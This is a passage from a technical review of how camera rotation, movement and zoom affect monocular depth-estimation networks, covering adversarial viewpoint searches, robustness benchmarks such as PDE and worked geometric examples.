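This ideal requires only self-consistency, so a network that always halved every distance would meet it. A good but imperfect network might also justifiably break it, for example if the strip that enters at the border shows a door whose size helps determine the scale of the room.

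Studies differ in how strictly they apply the ideal. Nugent and colleagues rotate the depth map back after a roll and compare it with the original prediction. They consider self-consistency ill-defined where the true depth changes, so for yaw and pitch they measure how much the error against the true depth varies. This is cautious, since the ratio Z′/Z would allow a direct comparison for networks that predict metres. Zhan and colleagues rotate reconstructed objects back by the known angle before comparing their placement, but they test the depth networks themselves more leniently. There they fit the best rotation, translation and scale between the two predicted shapes of an object, so their score measures whether the shape has changed and ignores errors in the object's position or overall size. They also include only objects completely visible in both views.

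For networks that predict inverse depth up to scale and shift, the ideal doesn't apply directly. If such a network recovers the layout perfectly but adds 0.125 to every inverse depth, it places the point at 2.67 m instead of 4 m. The rotation formula turns 2.67 m into 2.39 m. But the true depth after the turn is 3.59 m, so the network would output 1/(1/3.59 + 0.125) ≈ 2.48 m. The 3.5% gap between 2.39 m and 2.48 m comes entirely from the unknown constant. Nugent and colleagues leave these networks out of their self-consistency scores because they see no proper way to choose the scale and shift without the true depth.

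### The dolly zoom

One of the camera changes that Nugent and colleagues test, the dolly zoom, alters both the pose and the focal length. The camera moves backwards or forwards, which alone would make an object look smaller or larger, while the lens zooms to keep the object at roughly the same size in the image. Zooming alone would multiply every u and v by the same factor, with no parallax and no change in depth.

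Suppose an object 1 m tall stands 2 m from the camera. With f = 500 pixels, it is 250 pixels tall in the image. If the camera moves back 2 m and f doubles to 1,000 pixels, the object is still 250 pixels tall, although its depth has doubled. A second object of the same height, originally at 20 m, is now at 22 m and grows from 25 to about 45 pixels.

The sizes match only roughly because the object has depth. If its back is half a metre behind its front and just as tall, the back grows from 200 to 222 pixels while the front stays at 250. This flattening of perspective is one of the few clues in the object's image that the camera is further away. A network can confuse focal length with distance, so it is hard to attribute an error under a dolly zoom to the camera's position alone.

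## Searching a scene for the viewpoint with the worst depth estimate

To search for an adversarial viewpoint, a tester needs a scene that a program can draw from any camera pose. Write x(R, t) for the image that the camera would take at pose (R, t), y(R, t) for the true depth map at that pose, and D for the depth network. An adversarial viewpoint is a pose that solves, at least approximately,

maximise L(D(x(R, t)), y(R, t)), with (R, t) in A.

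L measures the error, as it did for pixel noise, and A is the set of poses the tester allows. A limits the search in the same way that the perturbation budget ε limits pixel noise. It might contain every pose within 50 cm and 20° of a starting view, or every position in a room at least 30 cm from any surface. Enlarging A can raise the worst error but not lower it, so a report of a bad viewpoint means little unless it states the range of poses searched.

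The 3D model supplies the true depth map y for each pose. To draw an image, a renderer finds the nearest surface behind each pixel and stores that surface's depth in a z-buffer, which is y for that view of the model.

A camera pose has only six numbers, far fewer than an image has colour values, but trying every combination is still slow. Testing ten values for each number means a million poses. At a tenth of a second per pose, one scene would take more than a day, and neighbouring views would still be far apart. Most testers therefore concentrate the search on regions where the error is already high or rising.

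With a differentiable renderer, the search can follow the gradient. The error depends on the pose in two ways, so the chain rule gives two terms:

dL/dpose = (∂L/∂D)(∂D/∂x)(∂x/∂pose) + (∂L/∂y)(∂y/∂pose).

The first term accounts for how moving the camera changes the image and, through the image, the prediction, while the second accounts for how it changes the true depth.

With an ordinary renderer, the tester can estimate the gradient by finite differences. If AbsRel is 0.118 at a yaw of 9° and 0.122 at 11°, the slope near 10° is about 0.002 per degree. For a viewpoint described by six numbers, each step takes 12 renderings, two for each number. For pixel noise, the same method would take two runs of the network for every colour value in the image.

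Both methods find a local maximum of the error, which may not be the global maximum over A. Testers can improve their chances by starting from many poses, but as with pixel noise, the largest error they find is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

### Earlier searches in object recognition

The idea of searching a 3D scene for a network's mistakes comes from object recognition. In *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) placed a renderer in front of an image classifier so that an attacker could change the scene rather than editing pixels directly. Their differentiable renderer could vary surface normals, lighting and material, but not position. To rotate and move objects in front of a fixed camera, they rendered the scene in Blender and estimated the gradient by finite differences.

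The tests with Blender used 102 images that the classifiers had labelled correctly. Pixel changes fooled AlexNet on 99 of the images and ResNet-34 on all 102. Changes to the lighting and to the object's rotation, position and colour fooled AlexNet on only 14 and ResNet-34 on only 6. The attack penalised visible changes to the image, and even a slight rotation alters many pixels, so the low counts reflect that penalty as well as the difficulty of the search.

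Zeng and colleagues also tried to reproduce successful pixel noise by adjusting the surfaces, lights and materials of the scene. On AlexNet, the false label remained in only 8 of 233 images. Their method found a corresponding physical change for almost none of the noise patterns.

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, dropped the requirement that the image look unchanged. They rendered 3D models of 30 vehicles and street objects against a plain background. The classifier Inception-v3 labelled 83% of ordinary views correctly. When the objects were placed at random positions and orientations, the classifier labelled only 3% of the median object's poses correctly. In some cases, turning the object by 8° to 10° changed a correct label to a wrong one.

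The 3% figure covers an extreme range of poses, including upside-down objects and objects so distant they appear tiny. The reported transfer rates between networks also need careful interpretation. Of the poses that fooled Inception-v3, 99.4% also fooled ResNet-50, but if ResNet-50 fails on nearly all random poses too, most of that overlap would occur by chance. The 75.5% transfer to YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different images, is harder to interpret without its error rate on random poses.

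Alcorn and colleagues used random sampling, finite differences and the gradients of a differentiable renderer to search for poses that would produce a chosen wrong label. The search landscape had many separate peaks, so they chose starting points for the gradient searches by trying ten random poses at each of 30 distances and keeping the most promising. The differentiable renderer produced poorer images than the ordinary one and was several orders of magnitude slower, which made finite differences a reasonable alternative.

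### ViewFool

*ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan et al., 2022) searches for adversarial viewpoints of real objects, for which no ready-made 3D model exists. It uses a neural radiance field (NeRF), a small network trained on photographs of an object taken from known positions. The NeRF returns a colour and a density for any point in space and viewing direction, and a program draws a new view by adding up the colours along each pixel's line of sight.

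A single worst pose is of limited use with a real camera, since nobody can place the camera exactly there and the NeRF differs slightly from the object. Dong and colleagues therefore searched for a whole distribution of bad viewpoints, p(v), where v holds three angles and three translations. They maximised

E[L(f(x(v)), c)] + λ·H(p),

where f is the classifier, c the correct label and E the average over viewpoints drawn from p. H is the entropy, which is larger when p is more spread out. Without it, the best distribution would shrink to a single point.

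To keep every viewpoint within bounds, they drew an unbounded number u from a normal distribution for each of the six parameters and converted it with v = a·tanh(u) + b. For an angle limited to between 20° and 160°, a is 70° and b is 90°. Then u = 1 gives about 143°, u = 3 gives about 159.7°, and no value of u gives more than 160°.

A NeRF is differentiable, but computing the gradient through a whole 400 by 400 image would have taken more than 300 GB of graphics memory, so Dong and colleagues used search gradients instead. In each round they drew 50 viewpoints from a distribution, measured the loss at each, and shifted the distribution towards the viewpoints with high losses. Suppose two draws lie 0.2 above and 0.2 below the centre of the distribution, with losses of 3 and 1. The estimated direction is (3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.2)/2 = 0.2, so the centre moves up. Over 100 rounds, the search uses 5,000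 renderings. It is a black-box method because it needs only the classifier's outputs.

They tested it on 100 synthetic objects, for which they could compare the NeRF image with an image of the object itself. The table shows how often ResNet-50 gave the wrong label:

| Allowed camera movement | Random views | Views from the learned distribution | Its central view, NeRF image | Its central view, object itself |
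|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 38% | 55% | 67% | 46% |
| Rotation | 52% | 84% | 96% | 92% |
| Both | 54% | 89% | 98% | 91% |

ResNet-50 was wrong on about 19% of the ordinary views used to train the NeRFs, 54% of random views within the wider limits, and 89% of the views found by the search. Most of the increase in errors came from rotation. Rotation here must mean that the camera swings around the object, because a camera that turned by up to 180° on the spot would lose sight of it. The figures are therefore weak evidence about a camera that turns in place within a room.

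With both kinds of movement allowed, the entropy term lowered the failure rate across the distribution from 92% to 89% but raised the failure rate on the object itself from 87% to 91%. For ViT-B/16, a transformer, the first rate fell from 85% to 82% and the second rose from 77% to 88%. The entropy term spread out the viewpoints, which made them less likely to exploit flaws in the NeRF.

A normal distribution has only one peak, but a network may fail from several unrelated directions. *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) raises this objection and adds that ViewFool is too slow to produce views for training a classifier. Dong and colleagues had suggested repeating the search from different starting points, which would find more of these directions but take even longer.

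### From labels to depth

Testing a depth network requires a new true depth map for every camera pose, whereas a classifier's correct label stays the same from every side of an object. This may be one reason why viewpoint searches took longer to reach depth networks. In *RenderBender*, Hull, Wang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 28 works related to attacks with differentiable rendering. Of the 24 that presented attacks, one targeted depth estimation, and it changed the texture of objects. They counted one attack that directly manipulated camera parameters, and it targeted face recognition.

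The earlier, similarly named *Adversarial View-Consistent Learning for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2019) solves a different problem. It trains a second network to pick the pose from which a predicted depth map, viewed as a 3D surface, looks most wrong. The photograph given to the depth network stays the same.

Narayan, Ohja and colleagues (2025) searched for new input views in *Breaking Depth Estimation Models with Semantic Adversarial Attacks*. Their master's project at Carnegie Mellon University, which they published as a website, is the most direct work on adversarial viewpoints for depth estimation. Narayan's CV lists a paper with the same title as under review for CVPR 2026, but a published version is hard to find.

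### The scenes and starting views

ViewFool moves the camera around one object, while Narayan and colleagues put it inside a furnished room and looked for failure trajectories, paths along which the depth estimate gradually gets worse. They wanted to find systematic weaknesses that random views might miss.

Narayan and colleagues used PyTorch3D, a differentiable renderer. They found too little variety among the existing indoor scenes compatible with it, so they built ten richly textured ones. For each scene, they converted public Blender models, merged all the objects into one mesh (a surface made of triangles) and combined all the textures into a single large image. PyTorch3D could then render the room and its z-buffer from any camera pose.

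The search needs starting views that are not inside a wall or a cupboard. Narayan and colleagues began at a point inside the room and measured the distance r to the nearest surface. They then moved the camera to a random point within a sphere of radius r and changed its orientation at random. The sphere contains no surface, so the move cannot pass through one. A camera 1.5 m from the nearest surface can move up to 1.5 m, but if it ends up 20 cm from a bookcase, its next move can be at most 20 cm.

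They repeated this for 100 iterations and discarded degenerate views, such as those with too little variety in the scene, to obtain 50 valid starting poses. Starting from many poses makes it less likely that every search ends at the same local maximum.

### Turning six numbers into a rotation

A gradient search makes small changes to the numbers that describe the camera. This is simple for position, which needs three coordinates, but harder for orientation. With yaw, pitch and roll, for example, angles of 359° and 1° are only 2° apart but differ by 358 as numbers. If the camera points straight up, yaw and roll turn it about the same axis, so the search loses one way to rotate it.

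Alcorn and colleagues dealt with the jump at 360° by storing the cosine and sine of each angle. Narayan and colleagues used six numbers that form two vectors, a and b, and turned them into a rotation matrix in three steps:

1. Divide a by its length to obtain the first column, r₁.
2. Subtract from b the part that points along r₁, which leaves b − (r₁·b)r₁, and divide the remainder by its length to obtain r₂.
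3. Take the cross product r₁ × r₂, which is perpendicular to both, as r₃.

Take a = (4, 0, 3) and b = (4, 2, 3). The length of a is 5, so r₁ = (0.8, 0, 0.6). The dot product r₁·b is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5. Subtracting 5r₁ = (4, 0, 3) from b leaves (0, 2, 0), so r₂ = (0, 1, 0). The cross product is r₃ = (−0.6, 0, 0.8). With these three columns, the matrix is

| | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 |
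| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |

This is a yaw of about 36.9°, the angle whose cosine is 0.8.

The same procedure still produces a proper rotation after a gradient step changes any of the six numbers. Changing the matrix entries directly would usually stretch or skew the scene. The procedure fails only if a is zero, or if b is zero or parallel to a. The six numbers contain redundant information, since doubling a doesn't change the rotation. With the three position coordinates, the search has nine parameters for a camera that can move in only six independent ways.

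Narayan and colleagues compared this six-number description with two others and report that it gave smoother camera paths. The first alternative, a quaternion, uses four numbers whose squares must add up to 1, so the search has to rescale them after each step. The second, a Lie algebra description, uses three numbers that give the axis and angle of a turn. It needs no rescaling and suits small turns, but it can distort steps when the rotation is large.

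### The ordering loss

Narayan and colleagues used an ordinal loss for the search, which compares pairs of pixels within small patches of the image. They could have maximised AbsRel directly, but they were more interested in whether the network put surfaces in the wrong order, for example by placing a chair behind the wall it stands in front of.

Take two pixels i and j, and let Δp be the predicted depth at i minus the predicted depth at j. The true depths determine which formula applies:

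- log(1 + e^(−Δp)) if i is truly farther away than j
- log(1 + e^(Δp)) if i is truly nearer
- |Δp| if both are at the same depth

If i is truly farther and the network makes it farther by 1, the loss is log(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.31. If the network makes it nearer by 1, the loss is log(1 + e) ≈ 1.31. The table gives more values for the case where i is truly farther:

| Predicted depth at i minus that at j | Loss |
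|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 1.31 |
| −2 | 2.13 |

The losses in a patch add up, and the search moves the camera to increase the total.

Narayan and colleagues chose this loss partly because it works better when the scale and shift of the predictions are unknown. Adding the same constant to both depths leaves Δp unchanged, so the shift has no effect. The scale still affects the loss, since doubling every prediction turns a difference of −1 into −2 and raises the loss from 1.31 to 2.13. For a network that predicts inverse depth, such as MiDaS, the tester has to reverse the sign because larger values mean nearer points.

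Another weakness of using this loss to guide the search is that it is not zero for a perfect prediction. If one point is truly 3 m farther away than another and the network predicts this exactly, the loss is about 0.05. An exact prediction gives a loss of about 0.64 if the true difference is 10 cm. The search can therefore raise the loss by turning the camera towards a part of the room where depth varies little, even if the network makes no mistake there.

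This does not invalidate the final scores, because Narayan and colleagues scored the resulting views with AbsRel and δ1, and a perfect network would get perfect scores on both from any viewpoint. But the ordering loss could still steer the search away from the views with the largest AbsRel, so the search may underestimate the worst-case AbsRel.

### Keeping the camera away from surfaces

A camera pressed against a wall sees a blur of one colour, and a camera inside a cupboard sees surfaces that no real photograph would show. To discourage such views, Narayan and colleagues added a penalty based on the distance d from the camera to the nearest surface:

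max(0, d_th − d)²,

where d_th is a threshold. With a threshold of 50 cm, a camera at 60 cm would incur no penalty, one at 30 cm would incur 0.2² = 0.04, and one at 10 cm would incur 0.16. The search maximises the ordering loss while minimising this penalty, with a weight on each.

The penalty discourages the camera from approaching surfaces but does not prevent it, because a large enough gain in the ordering loss can outweigh the penalty. The distance is also unsigned, so if the camera passes through a wall, the penalty shrinks as it moves away from the wall on the other side.

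Narayan and colleagues describe no fixed limit on how far the camera may move or turn from its starting view, so A in the formal definition is roughly all the free space in the room, with every orientation allowed. By contrast, ViewFool sets a range for each of its six parameters. Without such limits, the result shows that the room contains bad views, but not how small a movement can turn a good estimate into a bad one. It also leaves open whether failure at an extreme pose should count as a flaw in the network.

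### Random, evolutionary and gradient search

Narayan and colleagues compared three ways to find views that produce large depth errors. One of them, random sampling, draws poses without learning from earlier results. It's easy to run and gives a reasonable estimate of typical sensitivity across the allowed poses, but it may miss a narrow region where the error is very high.

CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, learns from its samples without using gradients. It keeps a normal distribution over the camera parameters and repeats four steps:

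1. Draw a batch of poses from the distribution.
2. Render each one and measure the network's error.
3. Move the centre of the distribution towards the poses with the highest errors.
4. Stretch the distribution along directions that have led to higher errors, and adjust its overall size.

Suppose the error grows when the camera rises and tilts down at the same time, but not when it does only one of these. The best poses will then combine both movements, and the CMA-ES distribution will stretch in that combined direction. ViewFool's distribution cannot do this because it treats the six underlying numbers as independent. CMA-ES also uses its distribution to find good candidates, whereas ViewFool's distribution is the final result.

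The third method is gradient ascent. At each step, PyTorch3D renders the image and the true depth, the network predicts the depth, and the program computes how the loss would change with each of the nine camera parameters. The program then changes all nine slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Unlike the other two methods, gradient ascent requires access to the network's weights.

Gradient ascent did best with every rotation representation that Narayan and colleagues tried. It found more severe failures than random sampling and CMA-ES, and found them faster. This is plausible because one gradient gives information about all nine parameters. The size of the advantage would depend on how many renderings each method could use. It would also depend on whether the comparison counts views or computing time, since computing a gradient takes longer than running the network once.

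Results from object recognition suggest that gradient attacks are not always more effective than random changes. In *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) looked for the smallest change to a scene, including changes in camera pose, that would alter a network's answer. Their experiments mainly used rotation. VGG-16 correctly classified 98.6% of the original images. The strongest gradient attack reduced this to 48.5% and the weakest to 65.7%, while random rotations of up to 0.75 radians (43°) in either direction reduced it to 58.2%.

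Halton sampling, which spreads its trial points evenly over the range and uses no gradients, did more damage to VGG-16 than any gradient attack. On ResNet-50, a gradient attack did the most damage. Jain and colleagues attribute this difference to the attacks' settings. Another likely factor is that a gradient attack starts from the original view and can stop at a nearby peak, while Halton sampling covers the whole range. Evenly spread sampling is therefore a baseline that a gradient method should have to beat when the search covers only a few parameters.

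### What the search found

Before running the searches, Narayan and colleagues tested Depth Anything V2 with random rotations, using their own scenes and 3D-FRONT, a collection of synthetic furnished rooms. δ1 fell by about 25% relative to its average, and AbsRel worsened by about 29%. These are relative changes, so a δ1 of 0.90 would fall to about 0.68, and an AbsRel of 0.10 would rise to about 0.13. Elsewhere the team describes 25% as the largest drop that random sampling produced, so it is probably not typical.

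These percentages show that Depth Anything V2 is sensitive to camera orientation even when the rotations are random. They do not measure the effect of an adversarial viewpoint, which is chosen to make the depth estimate worse.

Narayan and colleagues then ran the search on four networks: MiDaS (largest version), ZoeDepth, Depth Anything V1 and Depth Anything V2. On average across the scenes, the more recent networks did better at the views the search found. Depth Anything V2, for example, had a higher δ1 and a lower AbsRel than older networks such as MiDaS. The researchers attribute this to large-scale synthetic training data and training on a teacher network's predictions.

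The ranking is believable but does not establish that explanation, because the four networks also differ in their encoders and amount of training data. A better score at a bad viewpoint also does not prove that a network is less sensitive to viewpoint. Suppose that between an ordinary view and the adversarial one, one network's AbsRel rises from 5% to 15% and another's from 12% to 20%. The first is more accurate at the adversarial view, but its error has tripled, while the second's has grown by two thirds. A test of sensitivity has to compare each network's score at the adversarial view with its own score at ordinary views.

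The choice of alignment could also change the gap between MiDaS and the newer networks.

The four networks tested are no longer the newest. *Depth Anything 3* (2025), which can estimate depth from one or more views, appeared a month before the team last revised its results. The team did not test Depth Anything 3, Depth Pro, MoGe or VGGT-Ω. The improvement from MiDaS to Depth Anything V2 gives some reason to expect the untested networks to do better, but comparable searches on them are hard to find.

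### Clipping and unstable paths

Narayan and colleagues report that the camera sometimes clipped through surfaces during their search, despite the penalty. When it did, the error jumped, and the search pursued these larger errors instead of settling on a meaningful failure. Because the search rewards large errors, it favours views with rendering faults. A tester therefore has to inspect the worst views before counting them as mistakes by the network.

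The paths were also hard to reproduce. Searches from the same starting pose did not settle reliably, even when the team fixed the random seed. Narayan and colleagues suspect this is because of the clipping and because the true depth changes at every step, which they say keeps shifting the search's target.

The second explanation is incomplete. The true depth changes as the camera moves, but for a fixed scene and network, each pose has one image, one true depth map and one loss, so the loss surface stays the same throughout the search. The difficulty is more likely that the loss changes sharply between nearby poses. Moving the camera a few centimetres past a door frame can bring a whole room into view, abruptly changing both the image and the true depth. Small rounding differences between runs could then send two searches in different directions.

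The team planned to try soft rasterisation. An ordinary renderer gives each pixel the colour of the triangle in front, so a pixel at an edge switches suddenly from one surface to another as the camera moves. Soft rasterisation blends the colours of nearby triangles, which makes the switch gradual and gives the search a more useful gradient. It also blurs edges, where depth networks often make mistakes, so the tester would need to render the final view normally and measure the error again.

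## How depth error grows as the camera turns or moves, and why

Adversarial searches target a network's worst views. To measure how much an ordinary change of view matters, testers instead vary the camera in a planned or random way and keep every result. The Carnegie Mellon team's random rotations were a small test of this kind. Larger tests now cover roll in detail and tilt in part, but little work covers changes in camera position.

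### The Princeton benchmark

PDE (Procedural Depth Evaluation), the benchmark that Nugent and colleagues built at Princeton, contains 38 scenes, each with a chair, desk, cabinet, fish or cactus as its main object. The scenes come from Infinigen, a program that generates indoor and outdoor 3D scenes from randomised rules. None of the tested networks had trained on Infinigen images. Nugent and colleagues changed one aspect of a scene at a time, using 12 kinds of change with up to 60 settings each, which gave 13,693 variations.

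Three of the 12 turn the camera or change its lens: roll, pan and tilt (tested together), and the dolly zoom. None of them moves the camera through the scene without also changing the lens or the objects.

The nine networks were MiDaS, ZoeDepth, both versions of Depth Anything, Depth Pro, UniDepthV2, MoGe, Metric3D V2 and Marigold. Metric3D V2 predicts depth in metres, and Marigold is an image generator that its developers retrained to produce depth maps. Nugent and colleagues scored only the main object's pixels and fitted the scale and shift on those pixels alone. If a network places a whole chair half a metre too far away but gets its shape right, its prediction still scores well.

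Let e₀ be the AbsRel in the base scene and e₁ to e_N the AbsRel in its variations. PDE has three measures:

- Average error: μ = (e₀ + e₁ + … + e_N)/(N + 1).
- Accuracy instability: σ = Σ(eᵢ − μ)²/N, which is larger when the error differs more between variations.
- Self-inconsistency: the average squared difference between the prediction in each variation and the prediction in the base scene, whatever the truth.

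Errors of 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8% have the same average as errors of 1.3, 1.7 and 2.1%, but the second set is less stable. The table gives the average over the nine networks for 11 of the 12 changes. Nugent and colleagues scored the twelfth separately. It puts the object somewhere unrelated to it, for example a chair under water.

| Change | Average error (AbsRel, %) | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly zoom | 1.94 | 0.55 |
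| Camera roll | 2.06 | 0.42 |
| Object bent or reshaped | 1.68 | 0.40 |
| New materials throughout the scene | 1.71 | 0.37 |
| Camera pan and tilt | 1.72 | 0.35 |
| Bars in front of the object | 1.97 | 0.35 |
| Object rotated | 1.74 | 0.31 |
| New material on the object | 1.77 | 0.31 |
| Object moved | 1.75 | 0.26 |
| New lighting | 1.72 | 0.18 |
| Object resized | 1.72 | 0.18 |

The published table has no units, but the errors must be percentages. If they were fractions, an average error would be 172%, which would contradict another of the benchmark's scores, that 81% of pixels under pan and tilt were within a factor of 1.028 of the true depth.

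The published instability values look like standard deviations in percentage points, although the formula for instability is a variance. Across the networks, one extra point of AbsRel goes with about 15 fewer points on the 1.028 score. Standard deviations for the two metrics should therefore differ by a factor of roughly 15, and variances by a factor of more than 200. Under pan and tilt, the published values differ by a factor of 17, with 0.35 for AbsRel and 5.92 for the 1.028 score. If the values are standard deviations, the error in a typical rolled view differs from the average by 0.42 points, or about a fifth of the average error. Under new lighting, the difference is about a tenth of the average error.

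In PDE, pan and tilt have the same average error as new lighting, 1.72%, but nearly twice the instability, so these networks' accuracy varies more from view to view. Roll and the dolly zoom also have higher instability than new lighting, and their average errors are 20% and 13% higher, respectively.

Nugent and colleagues call camera rotation much harder for the networks than changes to the object's pose. This is more true of roll than of pan and tilt, whose instability of 0.35 is close to the 0.31 for rotating the object. The comparison also depends on the alignment. When they fitted only a scale, for the five networks that allow it, the instability was 1.64 for roll, 1.08 for pan and tilt, 0.92 for lighting, and 1.77, the highest value, for new materials throughout the scene.

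None of these figures can be converted to an error per degree. Nugent and colleagues say only that changes that alter the true depth, such as pan and tilt, stayed within "a small neighborhood". Roll leaves the true depth values unchanged, so the researchers could turn the camera further, and the higher figures for roll may partly reflect larger angles.

Roll affects the networks unequally:

| Network | Error, new lighting (%) | Error, pan and tilt (%) | Error, roll (%) | Instability, roll |
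|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Pro | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.70 | 0.50 |
| UniDepthV2 | 1.35 | 1.28 | 1.71 | 0.32 |
| MoGe | 1.37 | 1.34 | 1.85 | 0.34 |
| Depth Anything V2 | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.89 | 0.47 |
| Metric3D V2 | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.81 | 0.37 |
| Depth Anything V1 | 1.83 | 1.80 | 2.15 | 0.44 |
| Marigold | 2.05 | 2.08 | 2.41 | 0.44 |
| MiDaS | 2.19 | 2.20 | 2.44 | 0.47 |
| ZoeDepth | 2.34 | 2.42 | 2.62 | 0.41 |

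Networks that are accurate on upright images can still become much less accurate when the camera rolls. The three networks that were most accurate under new lighting had the largest increases in error under roll. Depth Pro's error rose by 55%, MoGe's by 35% and UniDepthV2's by 27%, while the others' rose by between 7% and 18%. In one scene with a fish, Depth Pro did better than UniDepthV2 at small roll angles but worse at large ones, where Depth Pro placed the middle of the fish nearest to the camera instead of the head.

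The self-consistency scores show that roll also changes which parts of an object a network gets wrong. For the five networks with this score, predictions before and after a roll differed by 2.42% on average, while the rolled predictions differed from the truth by only 1.94%. If a network made the same mistakes in the rotated image, its predictions before and after the roll would match closely, however wrong they were. (These scores also appear to be plain percentages, despite the square in the formula.)

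### Rotating the same photograph

PDE covers rendered scenes and one object at a time. In *Breaking the Horizontal Prior*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested roll on 3,331 whole images from five public datasets. They rotated each image and its true depth map by a random angle, so the scene and the depth values stayed the same. The table shows AbsRel after alignment, in percent, for each range of angles. GenPercept, like Marigold, is built on an image generator. Distill Any Depth learned from the outputs of other depth networks.

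| Network | Upright | 0–15° | 0–45° | 0–90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | 9.6 | 10.9 | 11.9 | 12.7 |
| Distill Any Depth | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 13.1 |
| GenPercept | 13.0 | 14.3 | 16.4 | 18.5 |
| Marigold | 13.0 | 14.6 | 17.1 | 20.0 |

The error of Depth Anything V2 rose by 32% over the full range and Marigold's by 54%. The figure for Depth Anything V2 is an average, and its relative increase varied widely between datasets. Its error rose from 4.2% to 7.8% on ScanNet, which consists of indoor scenes, but only from 24.5% when upright to 26.8% on DIODE. In percentage points, the increases were more alike, between 2.3 and 4.1 on all five datasets.

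Rotating an image digitally makes each object cover fewer pixels, which turning a real camera does not do. The rotated image needs a larger canvas, which the network then shrinks to its working size. Tang and colleagues tested the effect of this shrinking by cropping the rotated images back to the original number of pixels. The error of their baseline network, which they had trained to imitate Depth Anything V2, fell slightly but still grew with the angle, so the loss of resolution is only part of the explanation.

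In results grouped into 15° steps, the error grew gradually up to about 60° and then fell again near 90°. The researchers attribute the fall partly to training photographs taken with the camera on its side and never turned upright, and their sample of training images contained a small cluster near 90°. Another plausible cause is that an image turned by exactly 90° fits its frame without empty corners.

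### Tilted panoramas

A 360° camera captures every direction, so no part of the scene enters or leaves the image when the camera tilts. Tilting only rearranges the pixels, and the straight-line distance to each point stays the same.

In *Sphere-Depth*, Gazzeh, Mazzola and colleagues (2026) took eight indoor panoramas and measured the positions of 37 landmarks in the room. The camera was within 1° of level for four panoramas and had a pitch and roll between 15° and 30° for the other four. They also levelled all eight panoramas by computation and ran four networks designed for panoramas on both versions.

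| Network | Error, all eight levelled | Error, four nearly level | Error, four strongly tilted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDNet | 0.21 | 0.23 | 1.38 |
| DepthAnywhere | 0.26 | 0.34 | 2.32 |
| BiFuse++ | 0.38 | 0.32 | 2.04 |
| SliceNet | 0.41 | 0.65 | 2.09 |

Gazzeh and colleagues label these errors as metres but define them as mean squared errors, which would be in square metres. If the definition is right, ACDNet's typical error rose from about 0.46 m on the levelled images to 1.17 m on the strongly tilted ones, an increase by a factor of 2.6, compared with 6.6 for the figures in the table.

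The tilted and nearly level groups contain different images, which could explain some of the gap between them, but not all of it. ACDNet's error averages 0.21 over the eight images after levelling. Even if four of them had no error, the four that were strongly tilted would average only 0.42, compared with 1.38 before levelling. The same calculation shows that different scenery can't fully explain the gap for the other three networks.

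Gazzeh and colleagues also took one panorama and simulated pitch and roll of up to 40° in either direction. ACDNet, DepthAnywhere and BiFuse++ did best near level and worst at the extremes. SliceNet's errors were asymmetric, and some strongly tilted versions gave lower errors than less tilted ones. SliceNet divides a panorama into vertical slices on the assumption that the camera is level.

These results show that orientation alone can cause large errors, but the figures do not apply to ordinary photographs. Tilting the camera bends the horizon in a flat panorama from a straight line into a wave, while the horizon in an ordinary photograph stays straight.

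### A camera that moves

In *Depth Anyviewpoint?*, Rode, Zhang and colleagues followed depth predictions along camera paths. They recorded 2,245 images in 23 real scenes and rendered 2,024 in seven synthetic ones. On each path, the camera either panned or moved in an arc, which changes both its position and its direction. They tested Depth Anything V1 and V2, Marigold, and the video networks DepthCrafter, ChronoDepth and Video Depth Anything.

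For each frame, they fitted the prediction to the known depth and used the fitted depth to place selected points in the room. They then measured warp error, the distance from a point's predicted position to its true position, and drift error, the distance from its predicted position to where the network placed it when it first appeared. Drift error therefore measures the predictions' self-consistency along the path.

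Suppose a network first places a point 1 m too far away and later only 20 cm too far away. The warp error falls from 1 m to 20 cm, while the drift error rises from zero to 80 cm. Rising drift therefore does not always mean that a network is getting worse. Rode and colleagues found that, on average, warp error fell while drift error rose for both versions of Depth Anything and for Video Depth Anything. ChronoDepth's drift grew sharply near the end of the real scenes without a matching change in its warp error.

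Rode and colleagues plot these results for arcs and pans together, so the plots do not show how much of the error comes from a change in camera position. Fitting each frame separately also removes any flicker in the overall scale, and such flicker would matter for a robot that uses the predictions directly.

PDE gives an indirect hint about sideways camera movement, because moving an object to the left changes its appearance in the same way as moving the camera to the right, although the background behaves differently. Moving the object gave an instability of 0.26, more than for lighting but less than for any of the camera changes. This suggests that small changes of position are easier for the networks than roll, at least when the score covers one object after alignment. It leaves open how they handle newly visible surfaces or a large change in camera height.

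### Height in the image as a clue to distance

Consider a level camera at height h above flat ground. A point on the ground at depth Z appears at a distance

v = fh/Z

below the horizon in the image, where f is the focal length. A network that knows f and h can turn this around and calculate Z = fh/v. Objects standing on the ground can be placed in the same way, from the point where they touch it. The method works for objects the network has never seen before, but it requires the network to find the horizon.

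In *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) found that four networks trained on driving images relied on an obstacle's vertical position in the image and largely ignored its apparent size. The networks only partly detected changes in the camera's pitch and roll, and small changes in pitch disturbed the estimated distance to obstacles. Zhao and colleagues cite the study as evidence of a strong built-in bias towards familiar camera poses.

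The geometry shows how large such errors could become. Take a camera 1.5 m above the ground with f = 500 pixels, and a ground point at a depth of 20 m. Suppose a network always assumes that the horizon runs level through the centre of the image:

| Camera | Point's distance below the image centre | Depth the network would infer |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 37.5 pixels | 20 m |
| Pitched down 1° | 28.7 pixels | 26.1 m |
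| Pitched up 1° | 46.3 pixels | 16.2 m |
| Rolled 5°, point 250 pixels to the side that drops | 59.1 pixels | 12.7 m |
| Rolled 5°, point 250 pixels to the side that rises | 15.6 pixels | 48.2 m |

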